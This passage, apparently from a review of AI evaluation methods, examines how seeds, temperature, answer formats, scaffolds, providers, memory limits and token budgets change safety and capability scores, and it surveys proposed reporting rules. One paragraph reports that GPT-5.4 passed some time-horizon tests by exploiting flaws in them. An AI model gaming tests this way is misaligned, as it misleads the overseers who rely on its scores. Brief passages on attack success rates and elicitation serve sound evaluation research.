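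Changing the seed can reverse the result for a single request, but most of these changes cancel in an overall refusal rate, as they did in the biology test. The study's warning that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model therefore applies more to single requests than to overall rates. Even if the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of the roughly 170 requests that flip at a temperature of one, its refusal rate would typically vary between runs by only 0.7 percentage points. Evaluators need to repeat a particular dangerous request to learn whether a model will refuse it, but adding requests usually does more to improve a comparison of overall rates.

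Copyright requests also stand out for their inconsistent labels in the analysis of Llama 3.1 8B. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs received the most common label, while this was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Models and judges are both least consistent where people disagree about what counts as harm.

### Success rates over different numbers of tries

Security testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they got a model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this term covers several estimands, including the chance that a single response complies and the chance that at least one of many responses does.

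The main example is a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. If tries are independent, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The comparison could therefore have favoured the first method even if the two were equally effective on each try.

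Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The same applies when one developer reports compliance on a single try and a competitor reports it over 50 tries. When both use the same number of tries, the comparison is valid for that number.

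### Multiple choice and open answers

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions from four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold made the model reason in steps, and another added a critic. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the results. Direct answers were safe 72.8% of the time. The first two scaffolds changed this by less than one percentage point, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 percentage points.

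Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question. Gringras therefore gave five of the models the same questions with and without options. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, or of correct answers for the two factual controls in the last rows. An answer to a sycophancy question is safe if it does not simply side with the user's stated opinion.

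| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 83.0 | 99.2 | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Multiple choice made the models look less safe and more knowledgeable. The paper's discussion says at one point that multiple choice inflates safety scores, but the data show that it lowers them. Within either format, map-reduce typically changed the score by less than two points.

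Gringras's conclusion that answer format matters more than any scaffold holds for sycophancy and BBQ when format is compared with map-reduce's average effect of 7.3 points, but it does not hold for TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, map-reduce cut accuracy from 83.1% to 63.6%, while open answers raised it, so open answering cannot itself have caused the loss. The more likely cause, which Gringras also describes, is that the model works on the parts without seeing the options and then has to pick a letter. Including the options with the parts recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss in four models. GPT-5.2 recovered the least and remained 8.7 points below its direct score, so map-reduce itself also seems to lower accuracy.

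### Error or a different question

The gap between formats could partly be due to grading error. Software graded the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open ones, and a lenient judge would raise the open scores. Open answers did no better on the questions about AI, which is evidence against general leniency. However, when GPT-5.2 regraded a sample of 200 answers, it was about four points stricter than the original grading. If that difference applies to the open answers, it could explain most of the gap on TruthfulQA, though not the larger gaps.

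On BBQ and sycophancy, the models seem to do something different in each format. BBQ includes stories that don't contain enough information to answer the question, such as which of two people committed a theft. The models nearly always said so in open answers, but they sometimes picked a person when given options, and these ambiguous stories produced 76% of the gap. In the sycophancy questions, the options show the model the answer that the user wants to hear. Format is therefore a definitional setting here, as it was in the biology test.

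The right format depends on how the model will be used. Gringras suggests that multiple choice matches tasks where a model selects from a list, such as classifying documents, and that open answers match conversation. A developer misuses the multiple-choice score by presenting it as evidence about how a chatbot talks to people.

Part of a high open-answer score can come from the model being free not to choose. In a control where models had to commit to a position, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 80% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 only 40%. In conversation, a model can decline to choose, and that is often the right response, but a system that must act on an answer may not have that option.

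### Evidence from larger models

The reversals in *SafetyRepro* come from three small models, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on consumer hardware. Three models form only three pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Kendall's correlation from 1 to 0.33. Compression probably matters less, since using 16-bit precision in a smaller set of configurations changed the typical score by 1.7 points and the order of the models in 1 of 18 cases.

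Using larger models helped on some benchmarks but not on others. Li and colleagues tested larger versions of two of the models with two templates and both scoring methods. The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores across the four combinations of template and scoring method.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Yi-1.5 9B | Yi-1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
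| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |

XSTest, where every order was possible, became nearly insensitive to these settings. TruthfulQA and BBQ stayed at least as sensitive as before. Switching between likelihoods and free text raised the reversal rate most on these two benchmarks.

In the scaffolding study, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on multiple-choice sycophancy questions but trailed it by 15 points when the answers were open-ended. Each gap is only about two standard errors, because the comparison used fewer than a hundred questions. In the main experiment, with 500 multiple-choice questions and no scaffold, Opus 4.6 led by 6.4 points. The reversal may therefore depend on which questions the smaller test included and on how its scores mix direct answers with map-reduce. An earlier Claude model also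 wrote the original questions, which might help or harm Opus 4.6.

The extraction rule had a clearer effect on Gemini 3 Pro. Software could not find a choice in about 70% of its replies to the sycophancy questions, and the study counted those replies as unsafe. This gave Gemini a direct score of 6.0%, the lowest of the six models. Among the replies where the software found a choice, Gemini scored 31.2%, close to Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The lower score is therefore poor evidence about whether Gemini flatters its users.

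Gringras also varied the language inside a scaffold, from a neutral request to review the answer to an insistent request to search for bias. The neutral version changed BBQ scores by at most 3.4 points. Under the most insistent version, Mistral Large 2 fell from 88.7% to 66.7%, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 96.3% to 94.0%. The gap between the best and worst models more than tripled, yet all six kept the same order. On TruthfulQA, an equally insistent request to search for misconceptions raised every model's score, and Llama 4 Maverick rose from 69.0% to 87.7%. Mistral Large 2 went from 4.0 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.7 points behind it, and no other pair changed order.

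## What evaluators observe and disclose in practice

In everyday evaluation, many settings are defaults supplied by the software or the company hosting the model, not varied on purpose as in a crossed experiment. Studying the evaluations that laboratories, government institutes and independent testers run shows which defaults people use and how far their scores differ. But several settings usually differ at once, so readers can rarely tell what caused a gap between two published scores.

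### Defaults in libraries and at providers

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks. Its 198 science questions and the four answer options for each are fixed, and the evaluator supplies only a prompt and sampling settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompts and settings used by four popular libraries.

| Library | Instructions | System message | Default temperature |
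|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
| simple-evals | Think step by step, give the letter on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| openbench | Give the letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | Give the letter | None | 1.0 |

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences between settings were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. With 198 questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points. Still, developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs, so these defaults seem to have little effect on scores when a reasoning model answers short questions.

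Agents' scores are more sensitive to setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in benchmark setup, but found that the provider, the company that hosts the model, matters even more, especially for open models that many companies host.

One test ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and changed nothing else. Every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty answers, and some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. One provider never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

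These faults are unrelated to the models' capabilities. In this test, Epoch AI also counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its public results, it normally reruns until the errors are gone, so the test probably exaggerates the gaps that a careful evaluator would publish. But retrying doesn't catch everything, because a truncated answer can look like an ordinary wrong one. Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want independent scores when a model is new.

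A model name can refer to different models over time because some providers switch it to a newer model without notice, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. In *JudgeSense* (2026), an agent harness connected the names Sonnet and Opus to later models than the ones already tested directly. Only Haiku was available both directly and through the harness. The harness hid the temperature setting, and Haiku's verdicts became less consistent on both identical and reworded prompts, with the larger drop on identical prompts. The study measures sensitivity to wording as the gap between these two consistency rates, so Haiku appeared less sensitive to wording when it had actually become less reliable.

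### A safety judge without a temperature

Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, open-source software in which a language model judges whether answers pass a safety test. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. At that setting, verdicts on borderline answers changed between identical runs, and disagreement on a single answer reached about 50% over 20 runs.

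Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in the judge's verdicts but didn't eliminate it. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts, even when Tamba restricted the judge to its single most likely token. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so evaluators can't use this remedy with them.

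The seven answers were borderline cases, so the audit does not show how much an overall safety score would change. If a judge effectively flipped a coin on seven of a test's 200 answers, the pass rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the 20-point change that rewording a judge's instructions produced on HarmBench. The missing temperature matters more when one verdict can block a release or when the score is very close to a threshold.

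A noisy judge can still rank answers well. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 answers five times, with the answers drawn from three intended levels of sycophancy. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical standard deviation of an answer's scores from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between average scores and intended levels stayed at about 0.88. Averaging the five scores helped, as did the wide gaps between levels. Answers closer in sycophancy would be harder to rank.

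The temperature of the tested model can shift a safety score as well as add noise to it. In the refusal experiments for *The Instability of Safety*, compliance with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers suspect that some replies were too incoherent to count as compliance. A default of 1.0 may therefore make a model look slightly safer than it is.

### Why temperature zero still varies

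The same prompt often gives different text across runs at temperature zero, even though the output should be identical, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences in ordinary language models' outputs for the same request to changes in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending a request cannot control or see. The paper rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor's parallel threads finish in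 an unpredictable order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result every time.

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Because each new token depends on the text before it, the answers then drifted further apart. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors has similar effects, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change a long chain of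 thought and its final answer.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the new operations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can choose to accept the slowdown, but a customer of a commercial provider usually doesn't have that choice.

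Repeatable software would not make a judge more accurate. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some safety judges changed their preferences between runs at temperature zero, and notes that such a judge must have rated the two answers as almost equally safe. If the judge were repeatable, it would give the same verdict every time, and its verdicts would not show how close the decision was. Repeating the judgement at a higher temperature at least reveals the near tie.

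### Memory limits

While setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

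Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that engineers ran to find the cause of a gap they had observed and the size of the effect. They ran six versions of the test with the same model, harness and tasks, but with limits ranging from strict to none. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%.

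Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance cut the errors to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Going from triple to unlimited resources removed only another 1.6 points of errors, while success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would be unexplained. With ample memory, the agents could also use previously impossible approaches, such as installing large software packages. So in this benchmark, the memory limit acts as a numerical setting up to about three times the recommended amount and as a definitional one above that.

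On one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing standard data science packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours some models over others, which can reverse a ranking, although Anthropic does not report a reversal. The effect of the limit had the same direction in all the Anthropic models tested but varied in size. It was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

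Anthropic's staff have also noticed that scores fluctuate with the time of day, probably because providers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's procedure to set new limits for version 4.0 and gave every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never exceed. Defects in the tasks had also affected scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the rankings before and after the fixes had a correlation of 0.958.

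### Harnesses and token budgets

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that on long tasks the harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. An agent may finish a task with many steps only if the harness saves its progress and retries failed actions. As evidence, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work to keep the important parts available as the run gets longer.

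Token budgets give a clearer example of a capability that appears only under some settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack, and could not have told from the scores that the cap mattered.

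McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt to measure how much evaluators miss by stopping at typical published budgets (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
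| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, so it amounts to fewer than two extra solutions per run. The two largest gains also depend on a generous scoring rule. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and an attempt on these two benchmarks counted as a success if any answer was correct. In half the attempts, models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The 15.5-point gain is relevant to someone who can check answers, as an attacker often can by seeing whether an attack works. Someone who has to trust a single answer can expect a smaller gain, and scoring only the first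 or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

Token budgets also affect forecasts. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given probability. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first and lowers the measured horizons of the strongest models most.

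UK AISI knows that its 2.5-million cap understates what models can do. It kept the cap because, without one, models succeed so often on the existing tasks that their time horizons can't be calculated. The cap makes results comparable between models, but anyone who uses those results to judge danger needs to know that they seriously underestimate what models can do.

Changing the harness or the budget does not always make much difference. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, normally uses simple general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that commercial coding tools would do better. METR (2026) tested this by comparing time horizons across bootstrap samples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code from 8 million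 to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. This is consistent with AISI's findings, since METR started from a larger budget and used other tasks, and a bigger budget helps only if the smaller one was stopping runs that would have succeeded. METR's result slightly weakens the case for OpenAI's request that outside evaluators of its models include a run with its own Codex tool, though GPT-5 is older than the models OpenAI discusses.

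### The sensitivity of METR's task lengths

METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, it is 1.2 hours, and raising β to 0.8 lengthens it to 2.1 hours without changing the 50% horizon.

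Because the curve's slope and the horizon are fitted to the same data, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could correct this. METR (2026) had already warned that improving on hard tasks can similarly lower a model's 80% horizon.

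METR tried several other defensible choices. The table shows their effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. An asterisk marks effects on recent models generally.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes* | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower |
| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | 36% lower, very uncertain |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours* | 10% to 15% lower |

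Leaving out the public tasks has such a large effect mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them. The noise correction is needed because human times are rough, and the longest recorded times are probably overestimates.

METR points out that most reasonable choices keep the estimate within its published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. This is only partly reassuring because the intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they reflect random variation, whereas the alternatives in the table all lower the estimate. Correcting for noise and excluding the public tasks together gives 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR also tested which curve best predicted results on held-out tasks. The best predictor used the same slope for every model, and METR's figures imply that it gives an estimate of a little over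 8 hours for Opus 4.6.

A scoring decision can change the estimate more than all of this. GPT-5.4 first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and no longer counting those as successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

### What readers can find out

Evaluators' usual disclosures omit much of what readers need to compare scores. McFadyen and colleagues found budgets published in tokens, turns or hours, and had to convert them. They estimated a typical TerminalBench budget at between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. They measured their gain of 1.3 points from the top of that range, whereas AISI's article on the same research reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Depending on which figure they saw, readers could conclude that extra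 tokens help with software tasks hardly at all or a great deal.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on agents use a single run per task. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence of progress.

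Sometimes a disclosed detail lets readers bound the uncertainty in a score. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. Each model's score on the full benchmark could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 problems.

METR discloses more than most evaluators. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, a scaffold chosen for each model using separate practice tasks, and manual review of suspicious successes. METR also links to the data and analysis code, lists corrections by date, and warns that the current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can refit METR's curves but cannot rerun the evaluation.

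With automatic records, much of this would take little effort. SimpleAudit, the tool behind *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), stores the models, provider settings, sampling parameters, turn budget, grading rules and full transcript of every run. Such a record would have shown that a judge ran without a specified temperature, but not which temperature the provider used instead, how busy the server was, or whether the model behind the name had changed since the last run.

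## Proposed rules for reporting sensitivity

A full record of a run lets other people repeat it, but it doesn't show what another prompt or seed would have given. Some proposals for reporting this sensitivity would have authors publish the results for a list of settings, while others would have them calculate one figure and compare it with a pass mark.

### Running every defensible combination

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe multiverse analysis in four steps. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove the combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis with every remaining combination.

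Linde and colleagues give the example of a study which found that news outlets write more about China in countries that import more from it. Six decisions, such as which keywords count as a mention of China, gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all 144, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. Readers of the original study could not have known this because it reported only one combination. Linde and colleagues also want authors to report the combinations in which the software fails, which papers usually leave out.

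A *specification curve* plots the estimates from smallest to largest in an upper panel and marks the choices that produced each one in a lower panel. For the twelve sets of judge instructions that Zhang tried on DeepSeek V3's answers, the curve would run from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the lower panel would show that the four highest rates all came from the third wording.

A density plot (a smoothed histogram of the estimates) would hide that pattern. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that readers of such plots tend to mistake the most common estimate for the most probable one. How common an estimate is depends on which settings are included, so five near-copies of one prompt would create a peak around that prompt's score.

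Specification curves become unreadable when there are many combinations of analysis choices. A reanalysis of the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people plotted only 250 of its 1,728 combinations. *IPMAN* instead draws a decision tree and prunes it to the choices that matter most.

### Pass marks for circuits and features

Four proposals from the studies of circuits, features and benchmarks turn sensitivity into numbers.

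| Proposal | What changes between runs | Reported figures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap sample of inputs, at least 100 times | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Above 0.8 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | One choice in the scoring pipeline, by default the draw of examples | ICC; overlap of top features relative to chance | ICC of at least 0.5; overlap at least twice chance |
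| Li and colleagues | Template, sampling, solved examples, scoring rule | Range of scores; changes in verdicts and rankings | None |
| Barez and colleagues | Any reasonable settings | Range divided by mean | None |

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers add a caveat about a circuit's reliability if its Jaccard index is below 0.8, a threshold they call tentative. Two circuits of equal size must share 89% of their edges to reach 0.8, and Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap circuits averaged only 0.56. They also want researchers to say so if a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

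Large circuits can pass a fixed overlap threshold by chance. Two random selections of 90 components from the same 100 would pass, so authors should report the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the same size.

Van der Ben and colleagues adjust for chance, but their threshold of twice the chance level is easy for short lists to meet. In their experiments, two top-ten lists with only two features in common would have passed easily. Their other requirement, an ICC of at least 0.5, is much stricter. When the draw of examples varied, the highest ICC for any of their four scores on either model was 0.35. When the wording of the description varied instead, simulation and detection scores passed comfortably. A researcher who was free to choose what to vary could therefore pick a variation that the score would pass, which is a good reason to keep the draw of examples as the default.

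The study's reporting checklist has five entries: the corpus, how many examples the researchers used and how they selected them, the number of draws, the explainer model, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer model, probably because the study never varied it. It also omits the SAE's training seed, although changing the seed can replace many of the features.

### A disclosure card for benchmarks

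Li and colleagues' *SafetyRepro* proposes a card to accompany each benchmark score. The card lists the exact settings, a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of configurations. It also records how often the verdict and the ranking change, and what the evaluators did not vary.

The card measures changes in the verdict by the share of pairs of configurations that disagree. If a proportion *p* of *n* configurations pass, this share is

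2*np*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1).

DeepSeek V3 would have met a 20% limit under 3 of Zhang's 12 sets of instructions, so 27 of the 66 pairs of sets (41%) give opposite results. "Three of twelve passed" contains the same information and is easier to understand. The share of conflicting pairs is highest, slightly above 50%, when the limit is at the median score, even if the scores differ by only a tenth of a point. Li and colleagues therefore want the limit to come from outside the study.

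They admit that a developer who chooses the set of configurations can game the card. They describe the card as a starting point for research and say that someone other than the developer should govern any version used for regulation.

### Repeated samples per prompt

Evaluators can also send each prompt several times. This is a sensible minimum for safety tests because models sometimes refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. However, the value of repeating prompts depends on how evaluators combine the replies.

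When a model responds inconsistently to a request, evaluators should report the rate of harmful replies, because they are looking for occasional failures. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time. A single sample will miss the problem 90% of the time, and three samples will all miss it 73% of the time. Evaluators need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. A majority vote over three samples is worse than a single sample, because two or more of the three replies will be harmful only 2.8% of the time. Majority voting is suited to cases where a noisy judge grades the same reply several times.

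### The range divided by the mean

Barez and colleagues proposed a general index of sensitivity to settings, calculated as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the mean. A lower value means a more robust finding. *SafetyRepro* uses the same ratio for benchmark scores. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 14.0% and 69.3% with a mean of 54.0%, which gives an index of 1.02.

Like any range, the index tends to grow with the number of settings tried, though it can fall slightly if a new result raises the mean. If scores vary normally around 70 with a standard deviation of two points, the index's expected value is 0.03 for two settings, 0.07 for five, 0.09 for ten and 0.14 for a hundred. A result tested with a hundred prompts will therefore usually look less robust than the same result tested with two.

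The index is also unreliable when the mean is near zero, which is common for differences between models. In the invented comparison of models C and D, C's lead was +3, −2 and −3 points under the three answer formats. The range is 6 and the mean is −0.67, so the index is −9. Because lower values are meant to indicate greater robustness, this comparison would count as extremely robust even though the leader changes with the answer format. Taking the absolute value would fix the sign, but the index could still be very large just because the leads nearly cancel.

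The index also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a model's harmful-response rate varies from 2% to 4% with a mean of 3%, the index is 0.67. The same results expressed as safe responses vary from 96% to 98%, and the index is 0.02. A developer could therefore make the measurement look about 30 times as robust by reporting safe responses instead of harmful ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the first two weaknesses, so they also publish the lowest, average and highest scores. These three scores, reported with the number of settings, are more useful than the ratio. For comparing studies that tried different numbers of settings, the standard deviation is better than the range because it does not grow systematically with the number of settings. For a decision, the relevant comparison is between the range and the score's distance from the threshold. A four-point range is harmless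 if the score is 20 points from the threshold. Barez and colleagues say that their metrics are not the only correct ones, and that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis.

Even the full range ignores the uncertainty in each result, as Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) point out in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*. Rates of 4% and 6% could easily differ by chance if each comes from 50 requests, but not if each comes from 50,000. Saraceno and Calcagnì therefore represent each setting's result as a probability distribution and measure the distances between distributions.

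### Official guidance

Official requirements are much weaker than these proposals, and most are voluntary. NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wants to encourage "voluntary adoption" of such practices.

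The July 2026 joint guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and is also advisory. It recommends that evaluators who adjust a protocol between runs document "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". It also recommends that evaluators always score different models with the same criteria and graders, though they may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do.

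Using the same grader makes a comparison between models fairer, but each model's absolute rate still depends on that grader. This matters when the rate has to stay below a limit. The guide does not settle this case because its scope excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice is "a voluntary tool" that helps companies comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, who have extra duties under Article 55 of the Act. Those duties include evaluating the models with state-of-the-art protocols and documenting adversarial tests. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission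 can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Companies that sign the code accept more specific commitments. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to "adopt at least the state of the art". They may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The International Network notes that an appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility".

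The same appendix covers elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the duty as using methods that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception during model evaluation". The methods must also match what potential misusers could do. For dangerous capabilities, this suggests reporting the highest score over realistic settings, because a misuser can keep whichever prompt or tool works best. The requirement does not cover how to handle variation between judges.

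None of these duties specifies how many prompts, seeds or judges to use. An evaluator could meet the reproducibility requirement with a single unusual configuration, as long as others could rerun it and get the same result.

### The cost of extra runs

The number of combinations of settings grows quickly, and an evaluator who pays for each model call may not be able to run them all. Linde and colleagues suggest running a "mini-multiverse" of the most important combinations, or a random sample of the full set.

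Screening designs choose the sample more efficiently. Seven settings with two options each have 128 combinations, but a standard design can estimate the average effect of every setting by running eight of them. Each option appears in four of the eight runs, and every pair of options from different settings appears together equally often, so the effects of the other settings balance out.

The estimates are reliable only if the settings do not interact much. In Li and colleagues' free-text results, interactions, including those between models and settings, made up 41% to 54% of the variance. This is less of a problem for comparing two models, because evaluators can run the same eight combinations on both and analyse the difference in scores. The average effect of a setting on that difference is the interaction between model and setting. The design can therefore find most of the settings that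 favour one model, though it may miss or misattribute a reversal that occurs only when two settings change together.

Another way to save money is to use fewer test items per setting. Suppose a model's average harmful-response rate over reasonable settings is 20%, the true rates under different settings have a standard deviation of six points, and the evaluator can afford 600 requests. Using all 600 on one randomly chosen setting gives an error of about 6.2 points, almost all of it from the choice of setting. Splitting them across twelve settings, with 50 different requests for each, cuts the error to about 2.4 points.

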